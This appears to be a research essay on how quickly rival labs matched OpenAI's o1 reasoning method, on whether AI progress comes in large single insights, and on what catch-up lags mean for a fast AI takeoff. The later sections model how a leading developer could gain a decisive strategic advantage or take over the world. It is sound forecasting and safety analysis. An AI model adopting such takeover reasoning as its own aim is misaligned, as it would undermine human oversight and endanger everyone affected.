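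### Reproductions of R1

Rivals took months to match o1, whose method OpenAI kept secret, but a small reproduction of DeepSeek's work appeared five days after the company published its method and model. On 25 January 2025, a Hong Kong team described an attempt to recreate R1-Zero with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's. As Mercer and colleagues recount, the team used only 8,000 problems and no worked solutions. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on the AIME and from 52.4% to 77.2% on the easier MATH test. Its chains of thought also grew longer and began to include reflection on its own work.

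The team used PPO instead of GRPO, so DeepSeek's algorithm was not what had been missing. The paper was probably more useful for showing that the simple method was enough. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set out to rebuild what DeepSeek had not released, including the data and training software.

Five days and four months are not comparable, however, because the small model scored less than half of what R1-Zero did, and nobody reproduced R1 itself in five days. Five days is also very little time to build the software, train a model and write up the results, so the team may have started similar work before R1 came out. If so, this is partly another example of parallel research.

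DeepSeek had also released small models distilled from R1, so people who only wanted a capable model did not need to reproduce the method. The ability spread faster through these models than through the published method. In figures collected by Epoch AI, the distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME, well above the Hong Kong team's 33.3%, and even the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

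### If OpenAI had released nothing

The ten months before o1-preview come closest to testing what happens when the discoverer of a method doesn't publish it. From about November 2023, OpenAI had results that convinced Brown, but published nothing about them. During those months the press reported on Q*, at least one employee took knowledge of the method to a rival, and several companies trained models roughly as good as GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning would have cost them little. None of them released a reasoning model in that period, but DeepSeek and Alibaba both did within 76 days of o1-preview.

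Job changes, rumors and low costs can help other laboratories follow without a public release, but in those ten months they were not enough. Cheap training helps only a laboratory that has decided to try the method, and o1-preview gave laboratories a reason to try it. Distillation also depends on access to the model, unless someone steals or leaks the outputs. Epoch AI points out that a company can prevent most distillation by keeping its best models for itself or a few chosen customers.

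The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the release, because rivals' base models were improving throughout 2024, and some laboratories may only recently have become able to use the method. Work on the models released in November may also have begun before September.

Independent research could have ended OpenAI's lead without a release or leak. If DeepSeek ran its experiments with Qwen2-Math-7B before o1-preview came out, it would probably have built something like R1 without OpenAI's example. That might have taken longer, because one promising small model is a weaker reason to commit people and chips than a competitor's finished model. If DeepSeek ran them afterwards, Tülu 3 is the closest thing to an independent discovery, but it lacked o1's very long chains of thought.

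## How much one case can show about the size of insights

Seven years before o1, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Both thought it was impressive, but they disagreed about how much one impressive result should change anyone's mind about AI progress in general, and the same question applies to o1.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's earlier Go program used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it learned partly from expert games. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, had a single network and learned only by playing against itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that it was superhuman after three days and was the strongest version so far, without using any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. He remembered Hanson expecting, in the original debate, that accumulated knowledge and components built by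 many different firms would matter more than a system's basic design, and AlphaGo Zero seemed to count against that. Go programs had also gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far better than any human in about two years, without the self-improvement that Yudkowsky had thought would drive a takeoff.

Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He argued that reality was more extreme than his own position, and further still from Hanson's. This argument is legitimate, because a result can favor a view whose holder didn't expect it, as long as the result was even less likely on the other view. But neither man had written down a probability, so it is hard to say how much less likely it was.

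Hanson answered that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists. He had never claimed that there were no more to find, so he learned little from one more. In a 2018 post, he compared AlphaGo Zero to a big earthquake or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who knows that earthquakes vary enormously in size should expect a very large one now and then, and shouldn't much change their estimate of how sizes are distributed when it comes. He added that two such events in a row would be stronger evidence.

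The simple power law for the size of advances shows why he has a point. If the exponent α is 3, which makes the field granular, one advance in 1,000 is at least ten times the size of the smallest. If α is 1.1, which makes the field lumpy, about 79 in 1,000 are. A randomly chosen advance of that size would therefore favor the lumpy value by 79 to 1. But people notice the largest advances, not a random sample. Among 1,000 advances, the chance that at least one is that large is about 63% in the granular field and practically 100% in the lumpy one. Knowing that such an advance exists therefore favors the lumpy value by only about 1.6 to 1.

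Yudkowsky thought Hanson was making his position too hard to refute. Hanson had argued that AI systems were still narrow and that things would change once they became general. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, he asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". He wanted to know whether anyone would find out before then if the theory was wrong.

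### The citation test

Hanson proposed a test a few weeks later. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be concentrated in unusually few papers. He cited an article in *Science* that found that most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. He expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern, but he gave no figures for it.

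The test's weakness is that citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose the three best papers of the year in one field improve performance by factors of 10, 1.2 and 1.1, and those in another field by factors of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most, the citations look the same even though the first field is much lumpier. Hanson added this objection to his own post. He thought it unlikely to be right and wanted to see clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness. But disciplines would also have similar citation patterns if citations followed rank, so a normal result for machine learning would be only weak evidence that its lumpiness is typical, while an abnormal result would be more informative.

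Another problem with counting citations is that researchers who use the method behind reasoning models are likely to cite DeepSeek, because OpenAI never published its own version. Hanson also suggested looking at the value of patents, but that wouldn't help with a method that a company keeps secret.

### The same argument about o1

A small calculation shows what o1 can add. Call an advance large if it is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, which is roughly the estimate for reasoning training. Suppose that on a granular view such advances come once every eight years on average, and that on a lumpy view they come once every two years. These rates are invented. If large advances arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing exactly *n* of them in a given period follows the Poisson distribution,

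λ^*n* *e*^(−λ) / *n*!,

where λ is the expected number. Over seven years, λ is 7/8 = 0.875 on the granular view and 7/2 = 3.5 on the lumpy one.

| Large advances in seven years | Chance on the granular view | Chance on the lumpy view | Evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 3.0% | Granular, 13.8 to 1 |
| Exactly one | 36.5% | 10.6% | Granular, 3.5 to 1 |
| Exactly two | 16.0% | 18.5% | Lumpy, 1.2 to 1 |
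| Exactly three | 4.7% | 21.6% | Lumpy, 4.6 to 1 |
| At least one | 58.3% | 97.0% | Lumpy, 1.7 to 1 |

Someone who knows about o1 but hasn't checked the rest of the period knows only that there was at least one large advance. That favors the lumpy view by 0.970/0.583, or about 1.7 to 1, and would raise their confidence in it from 50% to about 62%. If they then check the rest of the period and find nothing else of that size, the evidence as a whole favors the granular view by 0.365/0.106, or about 3.5 to 1, and their confidence in the lumpy view falls to about 22%. The lumpy view loses support because it predicted three or four large advances and only one came.

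With these rates, each large advance multiplies the odds for the lumpy view by four, and each year without one multiplies them by about 0.69. It therefore takes a little under four years without a large advance to cancel the effect of one. Hanson made a similar point in a comment about terror attacks, saying that every day without a big attack is slight evidence that the danger has fallen. The table also supports his remark about two lumps, since a second one is enough to shift the evidence slightly in favor of the lumpy view.

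A constant rate is a questionable assumption, because far more people worked on AI in 2024 than in 2017. The advances aren't independent either, since reasoning training needed good base models first. A more realistic calculation would change the numbers, but it would still need a count of the other large advances.

### Which other advances to count

Astral Codex Ten's list of landmark discoveries includes the transformer in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022, and chain of thought with test-time compute in 2024. RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and it turned base models into usable chatbots. A seven-year period ending with o1-preview's release starts on 12 September 2017. The transformer paper came out that June, so the period contains only two of the three landmarks, and the evidence favors the lumpy view by 1.2 to 1. There is no good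 reason to prefer this starting date to one three months earlier, which would include the transformer and raise the ratio to about 4.2 to 1.

The list also ranks advances by fame, and a famous advance may not have been worth a tenfold increase in compute. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting at more than tenfold on mathematics and reasoning problems. For RLHF, it cites a result in which people liked a small model's answers as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger without RLHF. OpenAI's 2021 verifiers were worth a thirtyfold increase in model size on grade-school problems. If all three count, o1 was the fourth large advance in seven years, and the evidence favors the lumpy view by about 18 to 1.

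But each of these figures comes from a kind of test on which the method does especially well. RLHF presumably did much less for mathematics than for people's opinion of the answers. If a tenfold gain on one favorable test counts as a large advance, large advances are common, and someone with a granular view would never have said that they come only once every eight years. If only gains across a wide range of tasks count, the transformer and o1 may be the only large advances on this list. So whoever does the calculation has to fix the rates and the counting rule together, before looking at the record.

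A collection of improvements can also easily look like one advance. Situational Awareness reports that GPT-4's base model scored 5% on a set of tasks from METR, and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. By mid-2024, better post-training, tools and supporting software had raised the score to nearly 40%. No single idea accounts for all of this nearly eightfold rise from the same base model.

The choice of field matters as much as the choice of period. People discuss o1 because it was the most striking advance of its time, just as they discussed AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If a breakthrough in robotics, protein design or any of seven other fields would have impressed them equally, they were effectively watching ten fields. If the granular view is right and each field has one large advance every eight years on average, we should expect 8.75 across the ten fields in seven years. The chance of at least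 one would be 99.98%, so finding one would be almost no evidence against the granular view.

People also choose the measure after they have seen the result. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of informal research notes, quotes the remark that AlphaGo had many incremental technical precursors, but that they "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". People can present both AlphaGo and o1 as smooth progress by pointing to their precursors, or as jumps by pointing to their scores, whichever they prefer.

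The notes suggest that a better question is how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was. If a laboratory has several designs that are almost as good as its best one, its success did not depend on one insight. Outsiders can't answer the same question about OpenAI, because it hasn't published the scores of the special-purpose mathematics systems that its new method beat.

### Who expected reasoning models

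Predictions made beforehand avoid much of this trouble, because the forecaster can't choose the case or the measure to suit the result. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson argued in the original debate that people can't tell a theory that really explains the past from one fitted to it afterwards, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions.

Aschenbrenner came close to predicting o1 three months before its release. In Situational Awareness he described a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that models could do much more if they could use more computation while answering. He estimated that GPT-4 could keep a chain of thought coherent for only hundreds of tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like several months of work. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might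 be enough to teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for solutions, because it already had most of the raw ability.

He also tried to estimate the gain. In an experiment with the board game Hex, a program needed about 16 times as much test-time compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, using 10,000 times as much test-time compute might be worth roughly a thousandfold increase in pretraining. R1-Zero's solutions grew roughly tenfold in length during training. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in test-time compute is worth about a 6.8-fold increase in pretraining, which is close to the ninefold estimate for o1. The agreement may be luck, since the rule comes from a board game.

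Aschenbrenner's forecast was right about the method and roughly right about its effect, but it gives little support to the view that progress comes in large single insights. He expected the gain to come from "relatively small" improvements in method, and he listed it with several others, such as teaching models to use a computer. He thought that in deep learning, after many failed projects, "some version of the obvious and simple thing just works". He had also worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have known more than the public did. He expected laboratories' methods to diverge as they stopped publishing, and open-source projects to have a much harder time competing, but DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download seven months after the forecast.

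The clearest test with stated odds is a public bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI progress to be fairly continuous, unlike Yudkowsky. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms, with Christiano putting the chance of a gold medal at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

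In July 2025 an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for gold. Willison quotes its developers, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute instead of methods specific to the competition. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a team of three had taken on the project only a few months earlier. Google also reached gold that month, using what an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* called a slightly different approach. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

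Christiano counted the win as one bit of evidence, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Even that may be too much, because the result may favor ordinary optimism about the field as much as Yudkowsky's theory. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. Christiano also warned that the result would provide little evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automatic theorem proving. That caveat is weaker now, since the medals went to language models, which companies spend more on than any other kind of AI. But the gold medals can't count as Hanson's second big lump, because they came from a further development of the method behind o1.

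### What each view ruled out

A successful prediction is the strongest evidence when the other side predicted the opposite. Hanson's view allowed for reasoning models, because he expected a few large insights among many small ones. Several equally large advances in quick succession would have counted against his view, and so would a single advance that put its discoverer far ahead across most of the economy. Progress since o1 has been fast, but there has been no second jump as large.

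Yudkowsky's view also allowed for reasoning models, since he expected a few simple ideas to have large effects. But AlphaGo Zero impressed him because it could do without human knowledge, and even R1-Zero started from a base model trained on human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes a similar point about DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, which needed human games to get started.

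Yudkowsky has sometimes said what he thought the other side ruled out. In a published discussion with Christiano in November 2021, he said that the reported results of EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would if true be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. Two weeks earlier he had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a similar risk of being proved wrong. He named three developments that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own: the world economy doubling within four years, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. None of these concerns the size of insights, and Christiano concluded that they had found no clean disagreement of this kind that would be settled "before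 the end of days".

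## What the lag implies for a takeoff

R1 arrived 130 days after o1-preview. If rivals could match an insight worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute within months, no developer is likely to keep a monopoly on powerful AI for long while research continues at its ordinary pace. But if AI systems came to do most of the research, the leader might make years of progress in four months, and the same lag could leave everyone else far behind.

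### Four months at different speeds

Effective compute is the compute a developer uses for training, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. Suppose a leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Its effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If AI makes research on algorithms *s* times as fast, and a rival reaches each level *L* years after the leader, the leader is ahead by a factor of

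(5 × 3^*s*)^*L*.

With no speed-up (*s* = 1) and a lag of four months, the gap is 15^(1/3), or about 2.5. If the leader's algorithmic research becomes ten times as fast and the lag stays at four months, the gap is about 67. If the rival's research speeds up equally and its lag falls tenfold, to twelve days, the gap is only about 1.5. This is smaller than the original gap because compute still grows at its old rate, so it grows less in twelve days than in four months.

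The growth rates are assumptions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the first gap would be 2.2 instead of 2.5.

The formula also treats progress as smooth, but reasoning training produced a sudden jump. On mathematics and science tests, OpenAI's lead in late 2024 may have been closer to the ninefold estimate for o1 than to 2.5-fold, because the company had gained so much from one method. A company that finds a large insight gets further ahead than the average pace of progress would suggest, but rivals close that extra gap in one step when they copy the insight.

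### Research effort and calendar time

The gaps of 67 and 1.5 differ only because of the rival's lag, so it matters what the lag consists of. AI can shorten the time that people spend thinking, programming and designing experiments. It may do much less about a training run that occupies a data center for weeks. Suppose that AI makes the research part of a four-month lag ten times shorter and leaves the rest unchanged:

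| Fixed calendar time | Research time before the speed-up | New lag | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 0.4 months | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1.3 months | 3.9 |
| 2 months | 2 months | 2.2 months | 10 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 3.1 months | 26 |
| 4 months | None | 4 months | 67 |

Every month of the lag that AI cannot shorten multiplies the gap by about 2.6.

An insight's place in this table depends on what a rival has to redo to adopt it. Reasoning training is probably near the top, because a rival could add it to a base model it already had. A better base model design would be nearer the bottom, because every rival would have to repeat pretraining. If that takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes for a new training run, the gap is about 26.

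But developers can partly choose how long a training run lasts. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that a developer whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient could make its next run a third as long and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is 20 months. Eth and Davidson also expect developers to prefer short runs when progress is fast, since a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. A follower can also shorten its runs, but doing so uses up some of the efficiency gains it needs to catch up.

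Past lags offer a rough test of whether lags shrink as research speeds up or stay fixed in calendar time. After reasoning models appeared, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose more than twice as fast as before. If lags consisted entirely of research that had sped up by the same factor, they should have halved. Instead, the best open-weight models have trailed by about four months since January 2026, about as long as GPT-4 Turbo led on GPQA Diamond in 2023 and 2024. This is only weak evidence that lags are fixed in calendar time. Progress sped up largely because developers had a new method to scale, so there was no particular reason for copying to become faster.

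### Two cars on a ramp

A lag can stay at four months even if AI is very good at copying. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, came to see this after making a mistake in an earlier argument. That argument, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), was about a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with a 30-year technological lead during the Industrial Revolution could plausibly have conquered the world. He reasoned that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in the faster takeoff, and that leads of that length are fairly common.

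In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world.) If a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 25 a month, the lead is four months. If the rival starts finding 250 a month, the same 100 ideas give a lead of only twelve days. To keep a four-month lead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

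Whether the leader gets them depends on who produces the progress. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars driving up a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The gap of 67 corresponds to this case, in which each laboratory's research speeds up because its own AI improves, so the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later.

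If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries speed up its rival too. The leader gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time, which corresponds to the gap of 1.5. So the share of progress a leader makes privately may matter as much as how long training runs take. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of all the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

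One commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* objected that leaks and spying depend on people and might not speed up along with the technology, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would stop the lead from shrinking.

### How fast research might become

Davidson and Houlden, who work with the research organization Forethought, model what happens once AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. They expect progress in software (everything except the amount of compute) to become 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8, so the tenfold speed-up in these examples is near the middle of their range.

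A feedback loop then determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but improvements become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. In their model, each doubling of software takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the last, where *p* measures how much more gets done when researchers work in parallel. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, which is their median, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 9% more, and progress slows down again after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of further acceleration at about 60%.

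How much a four-month lead matters in a takeoff depends on how much progress could fit into four months. One estimate gives about a 40% chance that it could be at least three years of progress at recent rates, and about a 10% chance that it could be at least ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress means a thousandfold increase. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3.

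These odds depend on several assumptions that may fail. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI can already do all of the research and that the company never pauses to check a model's safety or legal risks. They also keep compute constant, which makes their estimate more cautious, because the leader would probably be adding chips. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

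Whether *r* is above 1 is especially uncertain. Researchers estimated *r* from years in which the supply of chips was growing, and more chips made more experiments possible. Each increase may also have made new easy discoveries possible at that scale. Adjusting for constant hardware, Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* is between 0.5 and 2. They give a 30% to 60% probability that software progress would keep accelerating on constant hardware.

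The model has only one developer in it, so it doesn't show what would happen to a rival. But by the same arithmetic, a large gap would probably be temporary. Software must eventually approach a limit, and as the leader slows down, a rival that remains four months behind will have less progress to make up. The leader would have a limited time to use its advantage, for example to build weapons or factories that its rival could not match later.

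### If the leader releases nothing

The companies that built reasoning models after o1 could see OpenAI's product and read what OpenAI said about the method. A developer in a takeoff might keep its best model for its own research, so rivals would have no announcement to learn from and no outputs to train on. The lag would then start with a discovery that only the developer knew about.

OpenAI apparently had a working method for ten months before it released o1-preview, and nobody else released a reasoning model in that time. At ordinary speed, a ten-month lag means a gap of about 9.6 times in effective compute. If algorithmic research were ten times as fast, the same lag would mean a gap of about 36,000 times. Davidson and Houlden think software could improve by a factor of a million or more before it reaches its limits, so a gap that large is not obviously impossible.

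However, rivals could use AI to look for the method themselves. If a discovery would take human researchers two years, AI that sped up the whole search tenfold would cut that to about ten weeks. Secrecy would therefore help a leader most if its rivals had not automated their own research.

Secrecy also costs money. Kokotajlo notes that a company that doesn't sell its innovations may lose out to competitors that do, since they can spend the income on research. On the other hand, a company known to be ahead finds it easier to attract investors and staff. A leader could get some of both benefits by selling an older model and keeping the newest one.

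### Chips and theft

A company that copies a method may still lack the compute to use it on the same scale. This hardly mattered in early 2025, when reinforcement learning still took little compute, but it would matter in a takeoff. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute grows fifteenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind, even if it copies every method the day it is discovered.

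Epoch AI adds that a company with more compute can also copy ideas from rivals with less, especially if those rivals publish them. If both sides benefit equally, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold. Ideas that work better at larger scale, such as the transformer, favor the company with the most chips.

Compute would also determine how many AI systems a company could run as researchers. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this gave the richest companies a benefit that was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in ability between companies could then widen even if the ratio of their chips stayed the same.

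Theft could shorten the lag. A rival that stole the leader's algorithms and newest model once a month would never be more than a month behind in software. With algorithmic research ten times as fast, a month's lag is a factor of 3^(10/12), or about 2.5, the same as the ordinary four-month gap. But the rival would have to keep stealing, because after a single theft, a leader with ten times as many chips could start to pull away again.

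Spies may also have fewer targets and less time than in earlier technological races. Kokotajlo suggests that no power took over the world during the Industrial Revolution partly because spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. In a takeoff, a single company could hold the important ideas, and spies could have only a few years or months to steal them. AI might make theft easier, though, if it helped attackers break into computers more than it helped defenders protect them.

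Stealing chips is harder than stealing software. Amodei thought a government could not always stop people from smuggling a few tens of thousands of chips into China, but could stop them from smuggling millions. He wrote that "$1B of economic activity can be hidden", but that it is hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

### A durable lead or a strong second place

Amodei's argument for a lasting lead depends on this limit. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might extend their lead by using it to build better AI.

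He presented this as a possibility and said it was unclear whether the situation would last. He also expected several American companies to have enough chips. So even if he is right, a local takeoff would still require one company to outrun competitors in the same country with similar hardware.

Brundage's essay contains a reply, although he was not answering Amodei. He thinks China would have very powerful military and economic capabilities even if the United States had far better models, because AI has turned out to be so easy to build. He also thinks nobody could stop China's AI development entirely without a ruinous war, and concludes that the United States will have to cooperate with China on some risks while competing with it.

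The two men are partly talking about different things. A country whose AI can design a dangerous weapon can do so no matter how much better another country's AI is. But whether the weapon still deters anyone may depend on the leading country's defenses, which could be years more advanced. Brundage's point is more convincing for a gap of 2.5 than for a gap of 1,000.

Equal AI capabilities would not guarantee a balance of power. Amodei worried that if the United States and China had equally good systems, China might take the lead by directing more of its talent, money and industry to military uses. So the length of a laboratory's lead isn't enough to determine who would benefit from a takeoff.

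### Research speed at Anthropic in late 2026

The best evidence on how much AI has already sped up research comes from Anthropic. Its public report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A private version gave a central estimate of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

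Later estimates were similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives several in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In late September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 later gave about 1.7.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. Researchers spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

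METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

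If points on this index rise with the logarithm of effective compute, the earlier formula suggests that a rival four months behind would now trail Anthropic by a factor of roughly 5.6 in effective compute, instead of 2.5. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to gaps of 3.2 to 15. Because compute was not growing any faster, algorithms would have to be improving at about 3.2 times their earlier pace to explain the whole change. That is well short of a tenfold speed-up, but the gap has already more than doubled, unless rivals have sped up too. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether they have.

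Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual output is not the same as a company's progress.

The two figures could still both be right. If AI makes half the work twelve times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so progress is about 1.85 times as fast. If a rival's four-month lag is split the same way, it would shrink to a little over two months, and even better AI couldn't bring it below two.

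METR's estimate may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But several forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up, including Greenblatt, who Mowshowitz reports had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR found that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident about this.

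Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about. By contrast, OpenAI had named its training method when it announced o1.

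When METR's report came out, Anthropic also had three strong models it had not released, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A competitor four months behind Anthropic's internal work would have been about three models behind, and could not have tested any of them or trained on their outputs.

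The public releases also made the speed-up harder to see. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. That argument failed once the internal models were included. The lag measured between public releases could therefore stay at four months while the leader's private lead grew.
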